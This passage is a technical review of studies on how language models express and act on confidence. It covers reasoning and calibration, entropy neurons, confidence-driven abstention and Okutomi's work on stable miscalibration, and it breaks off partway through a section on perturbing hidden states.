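*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reasoning can reduce overconfidence. It compares six open reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. All the models worked through the question, assessed their confidence and chose one of ten confidence ranges. On six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, are identical to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Without those two, the count is 21 of 24.

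Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% versus 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.21 versus 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 versus 0.64).

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then asked that model again for its answer and confidence. The table gives results for the same factual questions.

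| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 49% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Without phrases of doubt, such as "maybe" | 50% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 50% | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| No chain | 46% | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Another model edited the reasoning chains to remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. This raised ECE almost to the level without any chain, though the model still separated right from wrong answers better than it did without one. The result shows that the model states higher confidence after reading one-sided reasoning, even when accuracy is unchanged. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the model wrote such a chain itself.

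A second experiment, which involved no editing, showed ordinary assistants three examples of reasoning that considered alternatives. GLM-4's ECE on these questions fell from 0.34 to 0.13, and its accuracy rose by less than three points. Qwen2.5's ECE fell only from 0.31 to 0.27.

### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that beyond some point, more reasoning makes a model more overconfident. Their hypothesis lock-in model has three steps:

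1. The model picks an initial answer, which is wrong with probability ε.
2. It generates reasoning conditioned on that answer, so each new token is likely to support it. As supporting text accumulates, later tokens become even more likely to support it.
3. It states a confidence that rises with the share of the text that supports the answer.

Accuracy depends only on the first step, so it stays at 1 − ε however long the model reasons. Suppose ε is 0.3 and stated confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95 as the chain gets longer. The model starts calibrated on average and ends overconfident by 25 percentage points.

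The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the model leaves out the main reason for using a chain of thought, that later steps can correct earlier ones. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise an initial answer. The model also can't produce the full pattern they propose, in which ECE falls at first and then rises.

The experiment used 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question at four levels of reasoning, in three runs. In the table, mean confidence is accuracy plus the reported gap.

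| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

The reported ECEs can't be right if they cover the same answers as the other columns, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Even if they are right, they don't show the predicted pattern, since the lowest ECE came with the most reasoning. The gaps show the opposite of the paper's main claim. Overconfidence was greatest without reasoning and about half as large with the most reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only three.

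The rise in the gap between brief and step-by-step reasoning fits the lock-in idea better, as does one logic question that the model got wrong with full confidence both without reasoning and with brief reasoning. But only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable, and the excluded ones may have been less confident. The researchers tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results can't show the effect of reasoning.

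Hiremath and Hiremath also propose, but did not test, a rule that stops the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds estimated accuracy by some margin, such as 0.10. Accuracy could be estimated from agreement among several continuations, though they point out that the rule would then miss errors that every continuation repeats. Even with an accurate estimate, the rule would often stop Llama-3.1-8B at the first check and lose most of the gain in accuracy from reasoning, because the model was already overconfident by 49 points before any reasoning.

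### What decides the direction

Whether longer reasoning raises or lowers a model's stated confidence seems to depend on whether the extra steps can reveal a mistake. The model has reason to lower its confidence if it compares alternatives, but to raise it if it only defends its first answer. Hiremath and Hiremath prompted for the most reasoning by asking for several approaches and checks, so they changed the kind of reasoning as well as the amount. When Yoon and colleagues only made models continue, by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve.

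Comparing the long and short chains that a model happens to write doesn't isolate the effect of length. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), wrong answers often have longer chains than right ones, but harder questions can cause both the errors and the extra length. Length can also be mistaken for confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards chains with low token probabilities, and found that much of what the method detected was chain length.

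Longer reasoning is least likely to help when the model lacks the necessary information. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities by giving ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value.

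Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets consistently increased overconfidence. The models had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, which is hard to work out by reasoning alone. Reasoning models were 48.7% accurate, while a system that could search for evidence was 89.3% accurate.

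## Do language models regulate their own confidence?

Developers and users can change a model's confidence through rewards, temperature or prompts. Processes inside the model might also adjust it. Internal regulation requires a signal that tracks uncertainty, a process that uses the signal, and an effect on what the model writes or does. A probe that reads confidence from hidden states shows that the signal exists, but the signal may not affect anything.

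Psychologists make a similar distinction about people. In a 1990 framework, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens separated monitoring, in which a person assesses her own thinking, from control, in which she acts on that assessment. A student who judges that she hasn't yet learned a word is monitoring. If she then studies it longer, she is exercising control. She could also judge correctly that she hasn't learned the word but stop studying anyway.

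Predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, gives confidence a further role, which is to set how strongly new evidence counts. In a simple version,

new estimate = old estimate + w × (evidence − old estimate)

where w is the precision of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the old estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 °C and a thermometer reads 26. If she treats the two as equally precise, she settles on 23. If she treats her expectation as nine times as precise as the thermometer, she moves only to 20.6. Someone who is too sure of a belief therefore gives too little weight to evidence against it. The main experiments on language models test simpler kinds of regulation, in which a signal of uncertainty flattens the model's predictions or makes it decline to answer.

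### Neurons that shrink the logits

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied individual neurons in the last layer of several models. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. Normalization then rescales the hidden state to a standard size, and the output layer converts the result into one logit for each token.

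The output layer of GPT-2 Small almost ignores about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions, so they have little direct effect on the output and act through normalization instead. Their unusually large weights suggest that they are useful, because training penalizes large weights.

Suppose the part of the hidden state that the output layer responds to has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in a direction the output layer ignores. The total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Normalization then divides the hidden state by twice as much, which halves every logit, as doubling the temperature would. The predictions become less certain, but the order of the tokens doesn't change.

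To test this explanation, Stolfo's team fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalization factor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two changes were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the normalization factor was held fixed. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Meta's LLaMA 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B. In LLaMA 2, fixing these neurons at their average activations changed the spread of the predictions but rarely the top token.

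One entropy neuron in GPT-2 slightly raises the loss when the model is right but limits it when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the neuron was active when GPT-2 wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy". The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 had the same pattern.

Log loss explains why training would favor such a neuron. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the loss by 0.04 when that token is correct. When it is wrong, and the correct token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the loss falls by 1.6. The change therefore reduces average loss if the model is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time in such cases.

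### A signal that text is repeating

Repeated text provides the best evidence that something inside the model controls these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. The model became much more certain during the second copy, because it could predict each token from the first. The hedging neuron also became more active. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first copy lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In natural text containing a repeated run of six tokens, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%.

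Components called induction heads detect repetition and predict that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. Disabling the most important one cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to 4. But replacing that head's output with its average during repetition cut the activation only to about 8. The average contains little information about any particular token, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that text is repeating.

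This example has all three parts of regulation. However, the signal marks a situation where high confidence is risky, and the mechanism does not check whether the current prediction is true. It would not correct an error that came without such a signal.

Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If one token is 100 times as common as another, adding 0.1 times the log frequency to each logit multiplies the odds of the common token over the rarer one by 100^0.1, or about 1.6. Unlike shrinking all the logits uniformly, this can change which token is most likely.

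When Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions tend to move toward the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible default when the context gives little guidance. One of its token frequency neurons moves predictions toward these frequencies by making common tokens less likely. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons moved predictions toward or away from the token frequencies much more than token frequency neurons did.

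These experiments measured confidence mainly by the entropy of the next-token prediction, and did not test whether the neurons improve confidence in answers to questions. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and came out between 2019 and early 2024. The neurons may also depend on how developers train a model. When two versions of Pythia 160M were compared, the output layer responded less to some directions in the version trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Experiments on larger and newer models have instead studied hidden states and abstention.

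### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested control more directly by letting models decline to answer. They ran four phases with 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options each. The main results cover GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

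In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it with temperature scaling, using 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they also showed each model its answer and asked it to state its confidence. Models could not yet abstain, so neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

The second phase added abstention as a fifth option. The paper calls this free abstention, but the prompt pushed the models toward it. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

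| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Questions it abstained on | Accuracy on the rest | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's own figures for Gemma and Qwen are slightly higher and don't match those shares.

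The last column comes from a logistic model of the decision to abstain:

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁C + b₂D), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C is the corrected confidence from the first phase, and D is how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The chance of abstaining is one half when the expression in brackets is 0, so the implicit threshold is

C* = −(b₀ + b₂D) / b₁.

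For GPT-4o, the version that includes only confidence has b₀ = 2.75 and b₁ = −4.87, which gives a threshold of 0.56. The reported 77% fits the coefficients of a larger version that also includes the question's topic and wording, so the exact threshold is doubtful. The effect of confidence is more certain, since b₁ is similar in both versions. Near the threshold, raising confidence by 0.1 makes abstention about 12 percentage points less likely. At 0.2 above the threshold, GPT-4o would still abstain 27% of the time.

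Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with other explanations for the behavior, including the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search finds relevant text. For GPT-4o, confidence had a standardized effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any alternative. But confidence alone left much of the behavior unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for difficulty.

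The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, which would have given a statistical model little data to fit. But its tendency to answer nearly every question, even when urged to be careful, is relevant to whether models in general act on low confidence. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in all four models therefore applies only to models that abstained often enough to be analyzed.

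### Steering Gemma's hidden states

Confidence might predict abstention without causing it. In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's hidden states directly, a method known as activation steering. They selected questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase and ranked them by a margin:

margin = highest confidence in any of the four answers − confidence in abstaining

They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions with a high margin and for 25 with a low one. The difference between the averages was the steering vector. They then added it to the hidden states, or subtracted it from them, as Gemma processed 500 other questions. Adding it should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence.

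The strongest push toward confidence cut Gemma's abstention rate from about 28% without steering to 7.0%, and the strongest push away from confidence raised it to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 53.7% after the push toward confidence and 59.2% after the push away from it. Steering evidently changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to skip.

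A mediation analysis then divided the effect between two routes. Steering could shift confidence from abstaining to the answers, or it could change how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the total effect and the change in policy for 26%. (The shares need not add up to 100%, because the logistic model is not linear.)

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when its margin was negative. The analysis measured the shift in confidence as the change in that same margin, so it explained the decision to abstain largely by the quantity that determines it. The steering vector may also partly represent a tendency to abstain, as well as confidence in an answer, because mean confidence in abstaining was 0.12 on the high-margin questions used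 to build it and 0.27 on the low-margin ones. A vector built from the first phase, when abstaining was impossible, would separate the two better.

The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls abstention and varies with the probabilities of the answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate confidence as the cause of abstention.

### Instructed thresholds

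In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The logistic model gains a term for T. Setting its expression to 0 again gives the instructed threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

T* = shift + scale × C

with a small adjustment for difficulty. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so that T* equals its confidence. The table shows the fitted values for a question on which confidence is 80%. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted model.

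| Model | Scale | Shift | T* | Abstains when T = 0 | Abstains when T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 18% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 4% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 13% | 65% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 9% | 75% |

All four models responded to the instruction, and confidence from the first phase still helped to predict their decisions. For GPT-4o, confidence and the instructed threshold had almost equal standardized effects, 1.09 and 1.03. But no model followed the rule closely. GPT-4o was too cautious at every level of confidence. The paper describes DeepSeek as close to the ideal because its scale is near 1, but its decisions changed so gradually that it would still answer about a third of these questions when told to answer only if its confidence was above 100%.

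The prompt's wording also had a large effect. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show its ability under a favorable prompt rather than its usual behavior.

### When mistakes become more expensive

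In most real decisions nobody supplies a threshold, so a model has to infer one from how bad a wrong answer would be. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt used the same scoring as the abstention rewards described earlier, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, so the threshold for answering is again λ/(1 + λ), or 0.91 for a penalty of 10.

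The models almost never abstained at any penalty from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Their confidence should stay the same, because the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't affect whether the answer is true, but they should have abstained more often as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to abstain made little difference.

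The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. A decision is consistent if it is the best one given the model's stated confidence. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. The last column shows the score if a program had made every decision by applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence.

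| Model | Mean stated confidence | Consistent decisions | Actual score | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The losses have two causes. GPT-5-nano reported low confidence but answered anyway, which is a failure of control. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence was far too high (ECE 0.82), so it would still have lost heavily if it had acted on that confidence.

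Wang and colleagues take the gains in the last column as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The results support this only weakly. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, and all ten models scored below that on this exam even with the threshold applied. Most of the gain could come simply from answering less often. On GPQA Diamond, where accuracy was higher, three of the ten models scored slightly above 0 at these penalties with the threshold applied.

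### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies tested different abilities, so they don't necessarily disagree about whether models use their confidence. Kumaran's team tested whether a model abstains more on questions where its confidence is lower, while Wang's team tested whether it abstains more when errors carry a larger penalty. A model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would pass the first test but fail the second.

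The prompts differed too. The instructed thresholds were given as percentages, whereas a model given a penalty of 10 has to work out that the threshold is 91%. Wang's prompt allowed abstention but also asked for the model's "best answer", while the free-abstention prompt in the other study encouraged caution. Gemma's sensitivity to paraphrasing suggests that such differences matter. Llama's 4% abstention rate, which led to its exclusion, and Gemma's behavior with the original prompt both resemble Wang's results.

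The studies also used different measures of confidence. Wang and colleagues used only stated confidence, and acknowledge that a model's decisions might fit its internal probabilities better than its stated confidence. This difference in measures is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four of their models, even after they accounted for answer probability.

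These results are compatible. Models can abstain based on their confidence when a prompt encourages them to abstain or gives them a threshold, but the ten models in the penalty test didn't work out a suitable threshold from the penalty for errors. A more direct comparison would give the same models the same questions with a penalty of 10 in one prompt and a threshold of 91% in another. If the models abstained more only when given the threshold, the problem would be in working out a threshold from the penalty.

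### Why regulated confidence can still be miscalibrated

The evidence is strongest for monitoring. Gemma's hidden states just before it answered contained information about both its answer probability and its stated confidence. The evidence for control is partial, and comes from entropy neurons in small models and from abstention under favorable prompts. Neither kind of control requires an accurate signal. A thermostat whose thermometer reads three degrees too high still regulates a room's temperature, but keeps the room three degrees too cold.

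DeepSeek's raw answer probabilities were so high that the researchers needed a scaling temperature of 29.3 to calibrate them. Applied to a single confidence value, this temperature turns 0.9999 into 0.58. The corrected confidence still predicted DeepSeek's abstentions well. Like the invented Model C, a model could be extremely overconfident and still abstain on the right questions if its confidence cutoff for answering were also extremely high.

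A worse problem is that the confidence signals can be poor guides to whether an answer is right. On the test questions, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75 across the four models, and stated confidence only 0.53 to 0.60. Stated confidence still had its own effect on abstention, so the models' decisions depended partly on a signal that barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This helps explain why GPT-4o skipped more than half the questions but gained only five points of accuracy on the rest.

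Kumaran's team also trained a probe to predict from Gemma's hidden states whether its answer was correct. Adding the probe's output to the two measures of confidence did not improve predictions of whether Gemma would abstain. The team therefore found no sign that a separate error signal makes Gemma abstain when it is confidently wrong.

Neither mechanism checks confidence against the facts while the model is running. An entropy neuron's response depends on weights fixed in training, and an abstention rule uses whatever confidence value it receives. If that confidence is too high on some kind of question, the model will keep answering such questions. These experiments did not test whether the error would persist after small disturbances, as a stable state would.

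## Can a confident wrong answer be stable?

A state is stable if a system returns to it after a small disturbance. Stable miscalibration is the hypothesis that some confident wrong answers persist under small disturbances. Checks that reword a question or sample the answer again work best on fragile confident errors, which change under such disturbances, and would miss the stable ones.

The hypothesis that confident errors can be stable comes mainly from Akira Okutomi, who worked on it outside a regular job. Okutomi (2025), in *Stable but Miscalibrated*, started from the idea that confident errors come from unstable reasoning, found no clear sign of extra instability in them, and proposed stable miscalibration instead. The preprint first appeared on October 15, 2025, and Okutomi later revised it under the title *False Fixed Points*. Okutomi (2026) makes narrower claims in *Stable Miscalibration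 in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

Evidence for stable miscalibration has to show that a model's confident answers stay the same under disturbances, and that the answers that stay the same are wrong more often than their confidence implies. Finding a stable wrong answer is not enough, because even a calibrated model gets some confident answers wrong, and all of those errors could be stable.

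### Checking whether a judgement is warranted

Okutomi starts from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which divides knowing among three faculties. Sensibility supplies appearances, understanding organizes them under concepts, and reason keeps the understanding coherent and within the limits of possible experience. Reasoning beyond those limits produces what Kant calls transcendental illusion. Okutomi treats reason as a regulator in a feedback loop, and presents this as a guide to design rather than an interpretation of Kant.

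In practice, the system drafts an answer, checks whether its evidence justifies that answer, and only then commits to it, revises it or declines to judge. For example, a model asked for the capital of Saskatchewan might think of Saskatoon because it is the province's largest city, but its size doesn't justify the claim that it is the capital.

It is unclear whether Kantian wording in the prompt matters. In an early comparison of prompts, a generic request for critique barely changed mean confidence (0.873 compared with 0.875). Okutomi concludes that a prompt's wording has some effect, but that this comparison doesn't isolate an effect specific to Kantian wording.

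### A loop that settles on the wrong answer

The mathematical version uses the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. At each step the filter predicts the quantity, compares the prediction with a new observation, and corrects it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

The gain K determines how much weight the observation gets. When the filter measures a single quantity directly, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement noise. This is the same weight as in the thermometer example from predictive processing.

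A small invented example shows how such a loop can be stable and wrong. Suppose a system has to judge whether a quantity is above or below zero, and the correct answer is below. The system's estimate x changes at each step according to

new x = 0.5x + 1 + k(y − x)

where the evidence y is always −1. The first part, 0.5x + 1, is the system's internal model, which would settle at 2 on its own. The last part corrects the estimate toward the evidence, with gain k.

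A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. Setting the new x equal to the old one gives

x* = (1 − k) / (0.5 + k).

Each step multiplies any distance from this point by 0.5 − k, so the point is stable when that factor lies between −1 and 1.

| Gain k | Fixed point | Each step multiplies a disturbance by | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Above zero (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Above zero (wrong) |
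| 1.2 | −0.12 | −0.7 | Below zero (right) |

All three fixed points are stable. With no correction, an estimate pushed from 2 up to 3 returns through 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. With a gain of 0.5, any disturbance disappears in one step, but the estimate returns to a value on the wrong side of zero. Only the gain of 1.2 gives the right judgement, and it recovers most slowly. A disturbance of 1 becomes −0.7, then 0.49, then −0.34.

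The loop's stability depends only on the factor 0.5 − k. Where it settles also depends on the evidence and on the constant 1 in the internal model, which is the source of the error. The system needs a gain above 1 to settle on the correct side of zero, but a Kalman filter's gain for an update in this form is 0.5 × P / (P + R), which is always below 0.5. The filter's formula assumes that the internal model makes random errors, but this model is always off in the same direction.

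In the workshop paper, Okutomi writes the general case as z_new = Az + b + noise, where z is a list of numbers and A is a matrix. The fixed point is (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. This point can lie in a region that corresponds to the wrong answer, so a state in this system can be both stable and wrong. Okutomi calls the equation a simple abstraction and does not claim that a language model works this way.

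### The four factors of H-Risk

The preprint also defines H-Risk, short for hallucination risk, as a measure of how close a loop is to instability. It has four factors:

- The margin is 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which disturbances shrink at each step in the long run. It grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.
- Conditioning measures how much a disturbance can grow before it shrinks. If each step turns the pair (u, v) into (0.5u + 10v, 0.5v), every disturbance eventually dies away, but (0, 1) first becomes (10, 0.5).
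- Integrated sensitivity measures how much error accumulates over time.
- Innovation amplification compares the variance of the innovations, which are the differences between observations and predictions, with the variance of the measurement noise.

Okutomi calculates H-Risk by dividing each of the four factors by its value in a well-behaved reference system and multiplying the results, so the reference system has an H-Risk of 1. In simulations of linear systems, higher H-Risk was associated with more overconfident errors, even when the systems were formally stable.

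In the example with one quantity, however, H-Risk gives wrong answers a lower risk score than the correct one. Suppose the measurement noise and the random changes in the quantity each have a variance of 1. Accumulated error can be calculated by summing the squares of a disturbance that starts at 1 and dies away. If the system with a gain of 0.5 is the reference, H-Risk is 2.8 for a gain of 0, 1 for a gain of 0.5 and 16.8 for a gain of 1.2. Only the system with a gain of 1.2 answers correctly, yet it has by far the highest score. None of the four factors depends on the constant that causes the error, so H-Risk can detect fragile reasoning but not a stable mistake.

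Okutomi's formal account of critique has the same problem. It chooses the gain that minimizes prediction error plus a penalty for instability, and here the penalty would count against the only one of the three gains that gives the right answer.

Okutomi's experiments on language models use a simpler score than H-Risk, called H-proxy, which is based on a model's answers and confidence. Okutomi did not calculate H-Risk itself for any language model. Doing so would require measuring how each hidden state responds to every small change in the previous one, which takes too much computation for models of current size.

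### Does self-criticism remove confident errors?

For the workshop paper, Okutomi tested gpt-4.1-mini on 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 domains, such as medical epidemiology, travel geography and technical standards. Okutomi asked each question with three different prompts. One forced the model to say yes or no. A cautious prompt allowed it to abstain when a question gave too little information to answer responsibly. A self-critical prompt told it to check its answer first and also allowed it to abstain.

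The model stated a confidence with each answer, and Okutomi counted a wrong answer as a confident error if it was given with a confidence of at least 0.8. The last three columns of the table are shares of all 532 questions. The last column is calculated by assuming that the model gave the same answers as under the forced prompt but skipped questions at random.

| Prompt | Answered | Accuracy when answering | Wrong answers | Confident errors | Confident errors with random abstention |
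|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 100% | 63.9% | 36.1% | 21.1% | – |
| Cautious | 42.7% | 74.4% | 10.9% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Self-critical | 57.1% | 67.4% | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.0% |

Both prompts did better than random abstention, so answering fewer questions explains only part of the reduction in confident errors. But the self-critical prompt was not much better than chance at choosing which questions to skip. Random abstention would have left wrong answers on 20.6% of the questions, compared with 18.6% under the self-critical prompt. Most of its advantage over random abstention came from lower confidence in the remaining errors. The share of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 was 58% under the forced prompt and 34% under the self-critical prompt.

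The self-critical prompt also lowered the share of all questions that the model answered correctly from 63.9% to 38.5%, and the cautious prompt lowered it to 31.8%.

Okutomi's main score is the squared difference between the outcome and the probability the model gave to "yes". An abstention counts as a probability of 0.5, so its loss is always 0.25. If the model states a confidence p in answers that are right with probability q, its expected loss from answering is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), by the formula from the discussion of honest reporting. This exceeds 0.25 only when p is further from q than 0.5 is. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, abstaining helps only if the model is right less than 65% of the time. A calibrated model could never lower its expected loss by abstaining, so any gain from abstaining comes from avoiding badly calibrated answers.

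That may explain why the results varied by domain. The self-critical prompt lowered the average loss by 0.101 in medical epidemiology and 0.099 in social statistics, but raised it by 0.049 in literature and media and by 0.064 in technical standards.

An earlier version of the audit shows how easy it can be to improve on a very overconfident baseline. Okutomi used 367 questions and assigned a confidence of 0.8 to every definite answer instead of using the model's own number. Answers to the forced prompt were right 58% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.292. The cautious prompt lowered this loss by 0.055. The self-critical prompt lowered it by 0.042, the same reduction as refusing to answer every question would have given.

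### Making the gate explicit

In the prompts above, the model checks and answers in one response. Okutomi also built the gate as separate steps, in which the model gives an initial answer, checks whether the evidence warrants it, decides whether to revise or abstain, and states its final confidence.

In a pilot with 100 questions, this sequence produced no confident errors, compared with 40 under the forced prompt. The model still answered 43 questions and got 15 wrong, but none of the 15 counted as a confident error, whereas every wrong answer under the other three prompts did. It answered about as many questions as under the cautious prompt, but less accurately (65% compared with 75%). Loss fell by 0.038, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.084 to an increase of 0.008.

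The stricter, hard version of the gate did worse. It was right on only 49.7% of the questions it answered, no better than tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions. Forced answers were more accurate in both versions of the audit. Selecting questions at random should have roughly preserved that accuracy, so the strict gate evidently removed many good answers or changed them for the worse.

Okutomi also tried the self-critical prompt on 70 tasks from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, and the model declined 67% of them. So the prompt can make a model refuse difficult tasks, but the test did not measure whether the model refused the ones it would have got wrong.

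### What does H-proxy measure?

H-proxy is meant to identify domains where self-criticism would help. Each question's score is the standard deviation of the model's confidence across the three prompts, plus 1 if the forced answer was a confident error. Abstentions count as a confidence of 0.5. A domain's score is the average over its questions.

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with 0.9 confidence under the forced prompt and abstains under the other two. The standard deviation is about 0.2, so the question scores about 1.2. If the forced answer had been right, the question would have scored about 0.2. For confidences between 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation is below 0.3, so H-proxy is mostly a count of confident errors.

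Across the 11 domains, the workshop paper computes rank correlations between several scores and the improvement from the self-critical prompt.

| Score for each domain | Correlation with improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in confidence only | −0.04 | −0.65 to 0.64 |
| Rate of confident errors only | 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.97 |
| H-proxy | 0.71 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| Error rate under the forced prompt | 0.85 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
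| Brier score under the forced prompt | 0.88 | 0.55 to 1.00 |

Variation in confidence is the only part of H-proxy that resembles a measure of instability, but on its own it did not predict where self-criticism helps. Adding it to the rate of confident errors did not improve the correlation. The plain error rate was a better predictor than either, so Okutomi describes H-proxy as a diagnostic for labelled questions, not as the best predictor.

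Some of the correlation between H-proxy and improvement arises because both use the same forced-prompt answers. H-proxy counts the confident errors in those answers, and the improvement in a domain is the loss under the forced prompt minus the loss under the self-critical prompt. If the model happened to make many confident errors in one domain, both numbers would rise. Calculating H-proxy from half of the questions and the improvement from the other half would remove this overlap.

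The correlation also isn't evidence that miscalibration is stable. H-proxy would be high whether a domain had many confident errors because they are stable, because they are fragile, or because the questions are hard.

### Disturbing the hidden states

Okutomi's test of stability itself used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning. The models read 80 questions from the audit. For each question, Okutomi added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, and measured how far the hidden state at the last token moved:

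sensitivity = size of the hidden state's movement / size of the noise

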